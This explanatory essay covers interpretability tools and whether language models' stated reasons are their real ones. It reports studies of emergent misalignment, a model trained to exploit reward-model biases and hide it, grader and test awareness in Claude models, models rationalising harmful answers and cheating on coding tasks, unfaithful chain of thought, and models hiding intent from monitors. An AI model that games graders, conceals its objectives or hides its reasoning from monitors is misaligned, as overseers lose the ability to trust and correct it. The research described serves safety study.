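At each layer, the network represents each token as a list of numbers called the token's activations. In a large model the list has thousands of entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space. For example, the further the arrow reaches in the direction for grading, the more strongly the activations represent that concept.

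Researchers can find such a direction by recording the activations on prompts that mention grading and on matched prompts that do not, then subtracting one average from the other. They can then use the direction as a probe by comparing it with the activations on new text.

This works only for concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

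h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

- h is the list of activations for one token.
- d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions in the dictionary, usually called features.
- a₁, a₂ and so on are the strengths of the features on this token. Nearly all of them are zero, which is what "sparse" means here.
- b is a constant offset.

Researchers label each of the autoencoder's features by reading the passages on which it is most active and guessing what it stands for, or they have a language model do this.

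### Adding and removing a direction

Researchers can test whether a direction affects behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it writes. If adding the grading direction makes a model write more warnings, the concept can produce warnings. This is fairly weak evidence that it normally does, because the warnings a model writes without steering may have other causes.

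Internal ablation removes something from the trained network to see what changes. Unlike a training ablation, it needs no new training run. To remove a single direction v, researchers replace the activations h with:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here v has length 1, and h·v is the sum of the products of matching entries, which measures how far h extends along v. In two dimensions, let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, the part to remove is (h·v)v = (1.2, 1.6), and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). Nothing is left along v, since h′·v = 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

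Suppose, in the same example, that the researchers have the wrong direction. The concept lies along (1, 0), and (0, 1) carries something unrelated, such as the language of the conversation. The ablation then reduces the concept only from 2 to 0.8, leaving 40% of it, and changes the unrelated quantity from 1 to −0.6. The warnings could survive because enough of the concept remains to produce them, or stop because the ablation damaged something else.

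Activation patching is a gentler intervention. Researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another. For example, they could run the model on two soup plans that differ only in the courier's wage, making one profitable and the other unprofitable. They would then rerun the profitable plan, replacing one layer's activations at the wage with those from the unprofitable plan. If the model now warns the seller, information about the wage reaches the reply through that layer. But patching can reveal only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. If both plans came from a graded conversation, the comparison would not show how the grader affects the reply.

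### The characters behind emergent misalignment

A model trained to write insecure code nobody asked for may also start to praise Nazis. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied what changes inside GPT-4o when this happens. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning.

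The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the thousand features that had increased most. They kept the steering weak enough that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and selected the ten features that produced the most misalignment.

The researchers call the strongest of these features the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it is active on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by having it play a role. Adding the feature's direction to the original model made it answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one active on long stretches of satirical bad advice.

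The steering results suggest that the misaligned models depended on the direction as well as representing it, since they behaved better without it. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the models recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did. If steering had only been disrupting the network in general, the features would probably have caused similar damage.

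Wang and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, some of them nasty, and that fine-tuning on bad answers reinforces the nasty ones because they make such answers more likely. Invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model imitates a villain in 1% of its replies, and gives wrong advice in half of those replies and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 replies, 50 wrong ones come from the villain and 198 from the ordinary assistant. The villain accounts for about a fifth of the wrong advice but only 1% of all replies, so training that favours wrong advice also favours the villain.

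The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a small reasoning model, with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers. It too became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona. In Sober's terms, this was selection *for* inaccuracy, and the selection *of* an unpleasant character came with it. The persona may explain how misbehaviour spreads to other subjects, but the graders did not reward it.

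The toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before the model's behaviour changed. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. A developer might use such a feature as an early warning, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but its activity alone would not show that it was affecting the model's behaviour.

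The case was also an easy one because the researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that reliably produced it, and were comparing models separated by a short period of training. Months of reinforcement learning would change far more inside the network.

### Suppressing a concept while the model learns

Steering a finished model cannot show whether fine-tuning had to strengthen the villain concept to produce the misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this with concept ablation fine-tuning. They find directions that seem to represent an unwanted concept and remove them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, using the formula above. Strengthening the concept then cannot improve the model's performance in training, because anything added along those directions is removed. After fine-tuning, they test the model without removing the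 directions.

They applied this to models learning to write insecure code. The models gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers to general questions and still learned the coding task. The directions were removed only during training and restored for the test, so the improvement did not come from suppressing a misaligned persona that was still present. It seems that fine-tuning usually spreads the misbehaviour by strengthening something along these directions, and that a model can learn to write insecure code without it.

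The inference depends on what the directions represent. If they also represent, for example, the difference between code and conversation, removing them could keep what the model learned confined to code for a reason unrelated to villainy. Removing other directions of similar importance would help check this.

Supplying the unwanted concept during training can have the same effect as removing it. Preventative steering adds a direction for the unwanted trait during training but not afterwards. Like an inoculation prompt, this makes the bad examples less surprising to the model, so it doesn't need to learn the concept to fit them. Removal works differently, by making the concept useless for fitting the examples. Both methods should work if training would otherwise have strengthened the concept to fit the data.

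Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested their own implementation of the removal method in nine experiments where the training data taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. On average, it offered a worse trade-off between learning the wanted trait and preventing the unwanted one than preventative steering or inoculation prompting did, though the margins of error were wide. The removal method may still be the better test of how a trait arises, even if it prevents the trait less efficiently.

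None of the methods supports all three claims:

| Method | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or active feature | The network represents the concept | Whether the model uses it |
| Comparison before and after training | Training changed the representation | Whether the change affects behaviour |
| Steering towards the concept | The concept can produce the behaviour | Whether it normally does |
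| Ablation or patching | The behaviour depends on the concept, on the prompts tested | How it came to depend on it |
| Suppression during training | Training relied on the concept to produce this behaviour | Which property of the outputs the grader rewarded |
| Scoring replies written with and without the concept | The concept raises the score at this point in training | Whether it did so when the behaviour first appeared |

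### A hidden objective with a known history

Such conclusions are hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody knows the right answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) therefore built a model whose training history they knew and asked other researchers to work out what was wrong with it.

Researchers first trained a Claude model on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases but held back five. Further training taught it not to admit to any of this.

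The finished model also exploited the five biases that the researchers had held back. It had learned of them only from the documents, and no training had rewarded it for exploiting them. Separate habits would not produce this result, because the model had no opportunity to form one for each of these biases. Its behaviour seems to have depended on what it believed reward models score highly. As in other experiments with documents, some of the effect could come from imitation.

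Four teams that did not know about the training then had three days to investigate the model. Three teams could examine the network and search its training data, and all three discovered the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out the objective, and analysis of the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not discover the objective.

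The result shows that outsiders can sometimes find the reason a model acts on even when the model conceals it. It does not show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data, in which thousands of documents discussed the biases the model was exploiting. Developers trying to learn why their model flatters people will rarely have training documents that explain it.

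The model had learned to keep quiet when writing as the assistant, but it could still reveal what it knew when the researchers had it write the user's next message, a method that needed no access to its internals. Training against confession had changed what the assistant would say without removing the knowledge.

One model and four teams are too few to settle which tools are worth having. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if any guess was right, and repeated the exercise with different tools.

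With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models, and steering the targets towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Tools that use the targets' internals raised the average rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but hardly helped with comparable models that had learned from example conversations.

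These figures partly measure how well the investigator, a small language model, can use each tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes overlooked relevant evidence a tool had produced, or could not separate it from noise. The investigator also only has to identify the hidden behaviour. If it discovers flattery, it succeeds whether the model flatters people to please them or to please a reward model, so the benchmark can't show which tools best distinguish these reasons.

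### Grader awareness in two Claude models

The researchers had introduced the hidden objective themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the company's pre-release tests of the model, describes signs that ordinary training can also make a model attend to its grader. Early in training, the model's written reasoning sometimes included speculation about what a grader would check, although the task didn't mention one. In one case, the task was only to add a post to a shop's social media schedule. Anthropic found no clear examples of such open reasoning in the final model.

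Anthropic then looked for the same thing in the activations, using a natural language autoencoder, which includes a language model that describes the activations at one token in a short phrase. Anthropic applied it to fifty random tokens from each of tens of thousands of training episodes, and another model judged whether the phrases concerned a grader. In about 5% of the episodes, the phrases concerned a grader even though neither the prompt nor the text written by the model being trained mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model being trained seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader, although this figure includes some episodes whose prompts did refer to grading.

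Anthropic calls these results preliminary. They show only what the model represents, since the system card reports no experiment that suppressed grader awareness in Opus 4.8. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, adds that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights but have different safeguards, reported an experiment that did intervene. It examined grader awareness in coding training environments that Anthropic had already sorted by the risk that a model would exploit an AI grader. Grader awareness was much more common in the high-risk environments, where it increased during training. Probes built from contrasting prompts gave similar results. Sparse autoencoders did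 not detect grader awareness, perhaps because "somebody will grade this" is too complex an idea to have its own feature.

To test whether the awareness had any effect, the researchers took the activations on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" and compared them with the activations on versions saying that the assistant would be graded or was exploiting an AI judge. They then steered the model away from the difference, at every layer, and measured three habits:

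- presenting minor decisions as judgement calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- announcing that it had followed the user's instructions

All three became less common. The model's solutions and its approach to the programming stayed mostly the same, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. So the way the model presented its work, including its mentions of its own diligence, depended partly on its representation of a grader.

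The intervention also lowered the graders' scores for the model's conduct. This result is relevant to the claim about reinforcement, which internal evidence seldom addresses. If replies written with a grader in mind score higher than those written without one, the policy gradient will tend to strengthen awareness of the grader along with the habits. The rise in awareness during training is consistent with this. Both results resemble the growth of the grader gap in o3, which researchers measured by changing the model's beliefs.

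The researchers took these measurements at only one stage of training, so the model may have learned the habits first, because they scored well, and connected them with graders later. Steering earlier checkpoints in the same way could show which came first, and suppressing the direction throughout training could show whether the habits develop without it.

Grader awareness is also only part of the explanation. Anthropic rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, with more natural requests and elements of the software customers use. The habits became less common and the scores fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training prompts must also encourage the habits. Awareness was low in records of real use inside the company, which gives some reason to expect the model to present its work differently after training.

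All of these measurements come from a different version of the model than the one Anthropic released, and Anthropic warns that results for the released version could differ significantly. The researchers also did not steer the model towards grader awareness to see whether it would cheat more, which they describe as the direct test of whether such awareness encourages misalignment.

### Labels that say too much

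A feature's label is an interpretation of the passages that activate it, and it can imply more than the evidence supports. Two of the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment in GPT-4o are labelled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative". Steering with either one produces misalignment, though neither label indicates that it would. Either the labels fail to describe what these features do, or steering the model towards storytelling is enough to make it play a villain.

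Choosing features by their labels can also bias the result toward the expected answer. When Vetter and colleagues looked for the origins of emergent misalignment, they ranked features by how much fine-tuning had changed them, then selected from the ranking by hand, giving priority to features whose descriptions mentioned things like toxic content, manipulation or a mocking tone. This is a sensible way to look for harmful features, but it would pass over a cause whose description sounded harmless.

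Plain-English descriptions of a model's activations are even easier to over-interpret. In one transcript, Mythos 5 was supposed to search a collection of papers exhaustively, but it made one search, declared that there was nothing relevant and stopped. The natural language autoencoder described its activations with phrases such as "token budget exhaustion", although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. The model may have stopped because it wrongly believed it was running out of tokens, but the descriptions don't establish this. Anthropic cautions that they can be hallucinations, and that even a correct one shows only that the model associates its situation with the concept. Establishing the reason would require suppressing the concept and checking whether the model kept searching.

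### Damage and compensation

Any sufficiently large change to a model's activations will alter its behaviour, so a change in behaviour does not prove that the chosen direction mattered. Anthropic encountered this problem when it suppressed a related concept in Opus 4.8, the awareness of being tested. Deception and cooperation with misuse increased, which suggests that the model behaves better when it suspects a test. But steering with directions that should have been irrelevant, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", also increased misaligned behaviour, though by less.

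Only the part of the effect that exceeds the effect of the trains control is evidence about test awareness, and even that is uncertain because the steering made the model's writing measurably worse, especially for one of the three test-related directions. The researchers left one of the irrelevant directions out of a comparison because it had ruined the output. In the later experiment on grader awareness, Anthropic used steering weak enough to have a negligible effect on quality, so the reduction in self-praise is easier to interpret.

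Other parts of the network can cause the opposite error by compensating for an ablation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They disabled the components that copy "Mary" into the answer. The model could still usually complete the sentence, because other components, which had contributed little before, copied the name instead.

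An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the component was unused. Overdetermination in training data poses a similar problem, but here the backup component may have been inactive until the ablation, so measuring each component's contribution in normal use would not reveal the backup.

Researchers can respond by removing more. If Q is a table whose columns are several directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, the formula becomes:

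h′ = h − QQᵀh

This removes all of them at once. Researchers can also apply the removal at every layer, so later layers cannot restore the concept. Both steps reduce the chance of compensation but increase the risk of damage. A null result is more convincing if the same ablation stops the model from doing something that certainly requires the concept, such as answering "Is anyone going to mark this?"

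### Comparisons with simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, so researchers have compared them with less demanding ways of finding and using concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, reviews their use in probes. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers using features gathered from a whole passage seemed to beat classifiers using the raw activations. The advantage shrank when the raw-activation classifiers could also weigh information from the whole passage, so part of it had come from a weak baseline. The survey warns against generalising from this comparison, because studies with more favourable results differ from it in several ways.

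The evidence on steering is also mixed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Arad and colleagues (2025) suggest that the results depend heavily on which features are chosen. They distinguish features that respond to a concept in the text a model reads from features that affect what it writes, and they found that the same feature seldom does both well. A feature for grading might therefore activate at every mention of an exam but do almost nothing when researchers add it to the activations, while a feature that looks unrelated changes the model's behaviour. Labelling features by the text that activates them will thus favour the wrong kind for researchers who want to know which features the model's behaviour depends on.

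Simple directions also have limits. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested ways to make a small model, Gemma-2-2B, bring each of 500 concepts into its answers while still following instructions and writing fluently. Directions extracted from the activations had some success with 76 to 132 of the concepts, depending on the method. A small set of extra weights, trained separately for each concept, succeeded with 435. The best extracted direction scored 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the researchers doubled its strength, the text degenerated and the score fell to 0.017.

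Extra trained weights are probably better for controlling a model, but they are much less useful for finding out why it acts as it does, because training them can give the model a new way to produce a concept. One could train such weights to make any model talk about its grader, even one that has never taken graders into account. A direction extracted from the model's own activity at least comes from something that was already there, even if steering with it has a smaller effect.

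## Whether a model's stated reasons are its operating reasons

The easiest way to find out why a model warned the soup seller is to ask it. The model will produce a fluent explanation, which may be true. People also explain their choices fluently, and psychologists have studied how often those explanations are wrong.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

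Nisbett and Wilson think that people who explain their own behaviour usually don't observe its causes but pick one that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would. In another of their experiments, 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Omitting a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies made no detectable difference to the emotional impact. But 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect.

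Such guesses are right whenever the real cause is an obvious one. A language model should be good at making them, because its training data contain a vast number of people's explanations for their choices. So it could give a sensible reason for warning the soup seller without any access to the computation that produced the warning.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies don't show that people could never report such causes accurately. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the article's legacy mixed because it is cited constantly but no research programme continues its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which is the proper object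 of introspection. A shopper might know that she compared the stockings and chose the last pair without knowing why it looked best. This may answer the sceptics about introspection, but it doesn't help much here, because an operating reason is a cause of the decision.

### The same rules with different reasons

With a language model, researchers can supply the explanation themselves and then check whether anything depends on it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They wrote three constitutions, documents that set out how the model should behave, with the same five rules. The model should never game an evaluation, be honest, prefer six listed cheeses to six others, favour America, and not help anyone cause serious harm. The constitutions differed mainly in the reason they gave for these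 rules:

| Constitution | Reason for the rules | How the model explained recommending Monterey Jack |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare rules** | None | It is mild and melts beautifully |
| **Assigned rules** | The constitution assigns them | A rule in its constitution fixes its preferences |
| **Value-grounded rules** | They serve America's interests | Choosing it keeps money and jobs in America |

The researchers trained a copy of the model on each constitution, first with synthetic documents, then with demonstrations, and finally with reinforcement learning in which an AI judge scored the answers. Afterwards the models almost always chose the listed cheese over the unlisted one and the American company over the foreign one, which the original model rarely did. When asked why, the assigned-rules model cited its constitution and the value-grounded model cited benefits to America.

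The bare-rules model mostly gave other reasons. Its explanation of the Monterey Jack closely resembles the shoppers' explanations of the stockings. The original model seldom chose the listed cheeses, although they melted just as well, so training on a list changed the model's choice. The bare-rules constitution had even told the model not to treat taste or texture as reasons for its preferences.

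The other two models' explanations are closer to the truth because their constitutions did contain those reasons. But the reinforcement learning rewarded the explanations directly. Each training step included two questions about why the model follows its constitution, and an answer could earn the reward only if it gave the reason in that model's constitution. If nobody had asked for a reason, an answer that cited the constitution as its basis earned nothing. The models therefore learned both what reason to state and when to state it. The researchers also filtered the demonstrations so that the private reasoning in them was consistent with the constitution.

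### When further training rewards breaking the rules

Khursheed and colleagues then used reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules. In one version, the models earned reward for giving harmful answers to requests worded in a particular way, and in another, for cheating on coding tasks. If the supplied reasons had become operating reasons, and some of them supported the rules better than others, the three models should have resisted this training to different degrees.

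The models with constitutions hardly differed from one another in how well they resisted the training. Halfway through the first kind of training, they gave harmful answers to 60% of these test requests, compared with 82% for the original model at the same point. By the end, their rates had risen to between 85% and 91%, close to the original model's 92%. The value-grounded and assigned-rules models both learned to cheat on the coding tasks, and the difference between them was no larger than the difference between repeated runs. The assigned-rules model resisted better than the other two in one variant of the first kind of training, but not in other settings.

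A control experiment casts doubt on whether the rule against harm, or the reason behind it, caused the temporary resistance. The researchers trained another copy on the bare rules, leaving out the one against harm. Halfway through the further training, this copy gave harmful answers to 58.7% of the requests, within the 55.0% to 64.3% range of the models that had the rule. The resistance therefore seems to have come from something else in the constitutional training.

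In the value-grounded constitution, the model prefers Colby to Stilton because it wants American industry to succeed. Further reinforcement learning often weakened the preference for America but mostly left the preference for the listed cheeses intact. If the cheese preference depended on the preference for America, the two should have weakened together. No constitution consistently kept its preferences better than the others, so the value-grounded model probably followed the same pattern.

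The constitutional training had some lasting effects. Even after learning to cheat at coding, the models trained on constitutions cheated only about half as often as the original model on simple text tasks with exploitable grading. The size of this reduction did not depend noticeably on which reason they had learned. However, the researchers used one rather small model and trained only one copy on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference between the reasons.

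### Arguing that the rule does not apply

The models with constitutions still referred to their rules at the end of the training that rewarded harmful answers. The reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers included an argument that the rules did not cover the request. One model allowed a request about an improvised blade because it was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for the original model after the same further training, and its reasoning often treated a seriously harmful request as a routine problem to solve.

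Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach. Part of the difference arises because constitutional training taught the models to consider their rules. In about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, the reasoning included a statement that the request was harmful or a question about whether to answer it, compared with 24% for the original model. But even among answers with such reasoning, the models with constitutions narrowed the rule in about 72% of cases so that it didn't cover the request, compared with 25% for the original.

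The value-grounded model produced such arguments about as often as the other two models, and its arguments were of the same kind. In one example, it approves a request about crime on the grounds that the user only wants an analysis. If American interests had been its operating reason for avoiding harm, one might expect it to argue that the answer would not harm America.

Even if these arguments helped cause the harmful answers, they may not explain them. In one experiment, the researchers made each model begin its reasoning with a sentence about checking the request against its constitution. This produced fewer harmful answers than a neutral opening in 11 of 12 trained models, so the content of the reasoning had some effect on the answer. But most of the harmful behaviour remained. The original model reached nearly the same rate of harmful answers while rarely making such arguments, so the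 rewards could produce the behaviour without them.

The rewards may have favoured harmful answers while the earlier training had left the models with a habit of consulting their rules. A model that reads a rule as permitting the harmful answer can keep the habit and still earn the reward. "This is not serious harm" could then be a real step towards the answer, but the rewards would explain why the model reached that verdict.

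Khursheed and colleagues cite similar results from other experiments. Howe and Carroll (2025) found motivated reasoning when they trained a model towards some behaviour and then prompted it with a constitution that opposed that behaviour. Colognese and Ward (2026) gave models an anti-cheating character before rewarding them for cheating. The models that learned to cheat showed more motivated reasoning and more cheating that did not appear in their reasoning.

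Developers can see motivated reasoning, so a monitor could flag a model whose reasoning keeps finding exceptions to its rules. Monitoring may work less well for cheating. On one of the two coding tests, AI monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with constitutions than by the original model, apparently because the models with constitutions cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to recognise.

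### Why explained rules did better elsewhere

These results seem to conflict with earlier findings that models generalise better when they learn the reasons for their rules. Li and colleagues found that explanations made models much less likely to reinterpret a safety rule to excuse harm. Kutasov and colleagues found that responses with ethical reasoning improved Claude's behaviour far more than similar responses without it.

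The later training is an obvious difference, since Li and colleagues tested their models without first rewarding them for breaking the rules. Kutasov and colleagues reported that some effects of constitutional documents survived reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness. A reason that helps a model in unfamiliar situations may be too weak to withstand thousands of rewards for ignoring it. The charter experiment by Baines and colleagues is consistent with this, since a few conflicting examples overturned most of what the documents had taught.

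Later rewards can't be the whole explanation, because Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between the models trained on their constitutions even before the models learned to break the rules. The clearest hint of a difference was in the agentic misalignment evaluation. The assigned-rules model took harmful actions in 9.6% of samples and the bare-rules model in 6.5%, both more than the original model's 2.4%. The value-grounded model's rate of 3.7% was not distinguishable from the original's. Because each constitution had only one training run, it is hard to say whether the reason accounts for this difference.

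The reasons also differed. Li and colleagues explained the purpose of each rule, which helps a model decide what the rule covers. Knowing that harmful answers would damage trust in American AI is less useful for deciding whether a particular answer is harmful. The bare rules were also fairly detailed, so a reason had less to add. They specified, for instance, that a request's wording does not affect whether it is harmful.

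The two sets of findings are compatible, because an explanation can help a model apply a rule without being the reason it keeps following the rule. The American rationale was also an odd reason for honesty, and the model might have relied more on a better one.

### Whether written reasoning reveals what moved the answer

A reasoning model's chain of thought is also a stated reason, but the model writes it before committing to an answer, and developers often avoid scoring it directly. Researchers call the reasoning faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produces the answer.

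The usual test adds a cue to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. Suppose the cue changes a model's answer on 40 questions out of 100, and the model's reasoning cites the cue as an influence on 10 of those. The disclosure rate is then 25%. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

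Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, obtained a higher figure for DeepSeek-R1 with a different set of cues. DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. They also found evidence that training with reward models makes responses less faithful. This may be because reward models give lower scores to answers that admit to copying, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

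Disclosure also depends on the kind of cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a study by Cornish and Rogers that gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logical puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so the second rate could not be estimated from the first. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, because a model's reasoning can appear faithful and still omit a factor that a monitor needs to know about.

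The problem also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions and looked for inconsistencies. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and also answers yes when the rivers are swapped, at least one of its arguments is a rationalisation. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

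A cue in the prompt is also easier to test than a value in the weights, because researchers can delete the cue and see whether the answer changes. They have no equally simple way to remove a model's concern for its grader. Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have internally represented a grader in some training episodes where its writing never mentioned one, so reading its reasoning would not have revealed this.

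Training on a model's reasoning to make it more honest can backfire. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating than monitors that saw only its actions. But when training penalised reasoning that the monitor flagged, models learned to hide their intent. For this reason, Khursheed and colleagues did not score the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

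### What models can report about themselves

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models learned a behaviour from examples that never named it and could then describe it. For instance, a model trained on insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure.

This is knowledge of what the model does, which is easier to get than knowledge of why it does it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced such self-descriptions by training only a very small set of extra weights, and reproduced most of the effect by adding a single direction to the model's activations. They also found that this self-awareness is specific to the task. Perhaps the same direction makes the model both write insecure code and describe its code as insecure.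 The description would then be accurate and have the right cause, but we could not tell from it whether the model writes such code out of malice or because it expects approval.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes a result from Binder and colleagues (2025) which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson's readers showed no comparable advantage, since their accounts of the novel's effect matched the predictions of people who had not read the passage. But a model can predict its own behaviour without knowing the reason for it.

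Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested reports about internal states more directly by adding the direction for a known concept to a Claude model's activations and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, he injected a direction taken from text in capital letters, and the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. When he used the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything from which they could have inferred the concept.

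Lindsey also tested a model's reports about its intentions. He put an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked about it in the next turn. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. Its report therefore depended on an earlier internal state as well as the text, but someone who could alter that state could make the model claim an intention it never formed.

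Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is both accurate and grounded, meaning that the report would change if the internal state it describes were different. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer because it learned to do so in training, without inspecting its internal state. The value-grounded model's explanation of its cheese preferences could be ungrounded in the same way, even if true. Lindsey stresses that models usually fail at introspection and may embellish even a correct report. Models detected a planted concept one time in five, and that task is much easier than identifying which of several considerations produced a decision.

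### Endorsement and Claude's constitution

Anthropic has practical reasons for explaining its rules to Claude. In the constitution, it argues that unexplained constraints tend to generalise worse than good judgement combined with a few well-understood rules. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics. If Claude followed this rule even when it didn't help the user, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

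Anthropic also hopes that Claude will endorse its values after careful reflection. It expects imposed values to be brittle, and warns that they can "be rationalized away". The models in the gpt-oss-20b experiment did rationalise their rules away, and the one whose constitution gave a reason did so as readily as the others. But that model had only learned its reason from documents and rewards. The experiment did not test what happens when a model examines a reason and finds it convincing.

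Claude's agreement with its constitution is weak evidence that it holds the values described there, because training encourages the agreement. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the document, Claude uses the constitution to write synthetic training data, including material that helps it understand the constitution, responses in line with the constitution's values, and rankings of possible responses. Training on this data should make a later model more likely to endorse the constitution, whether or not the model's behaviour depends on the reasons given in it.

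Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be uncertain whether its introspective reports reflect what is happening inside it. It also gathers feedback from current Claude models and says it wants to know if Claude disagrees with something after genuine reflection. Disagreement may be more informative than praise, since most of the training pushes Claude toward agreement. It would be less informative if the training data had also taught Claude to raise a few polite objections.

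### What a trained explanation can show

Suppose a model tells the soup seller, "I want you to have a realistic picture." Before hearing this, a developer thinks it equally likely that the warning depends on the seller's interests and that it depends on the grader's approval. If training rewarded the explanation, a model of either kind might give it 95% of the time. The odds are then:

(0.50 × 0.95) : (0.50 × 0.95) = 1:1

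Because the model was trained to give this explanation, the developer learns nothing from it about whether the model cares about the seller or is driven by approval. Without that training, a model that cared about the seller might give the explanation 60% of the time, and an approval-driven one 20% of the time. Hearing it would then raise the odds that the model cares about the seller from even to 3:1.

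A model can learn to give the developer's reason for a behaviour without acting for that reason. The developer writes the reason down, training rewards the model for repeating it, and the model repeats it when asked. The explanation may still be true, because the same documents could teach a model both to care about users and to say so, much as a medical student can learn from one lecture both to wash her hands and why doctors do it.

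Leaving a model's explanations out of the reward would help keep its stated reasons accurate, but it probably wouldn't be enough. Pretraining has already taught the model which reasons sound good, and rewarding candid answers can also make candid-sounding explanations more likely.

### When a stated reason counts as evidence

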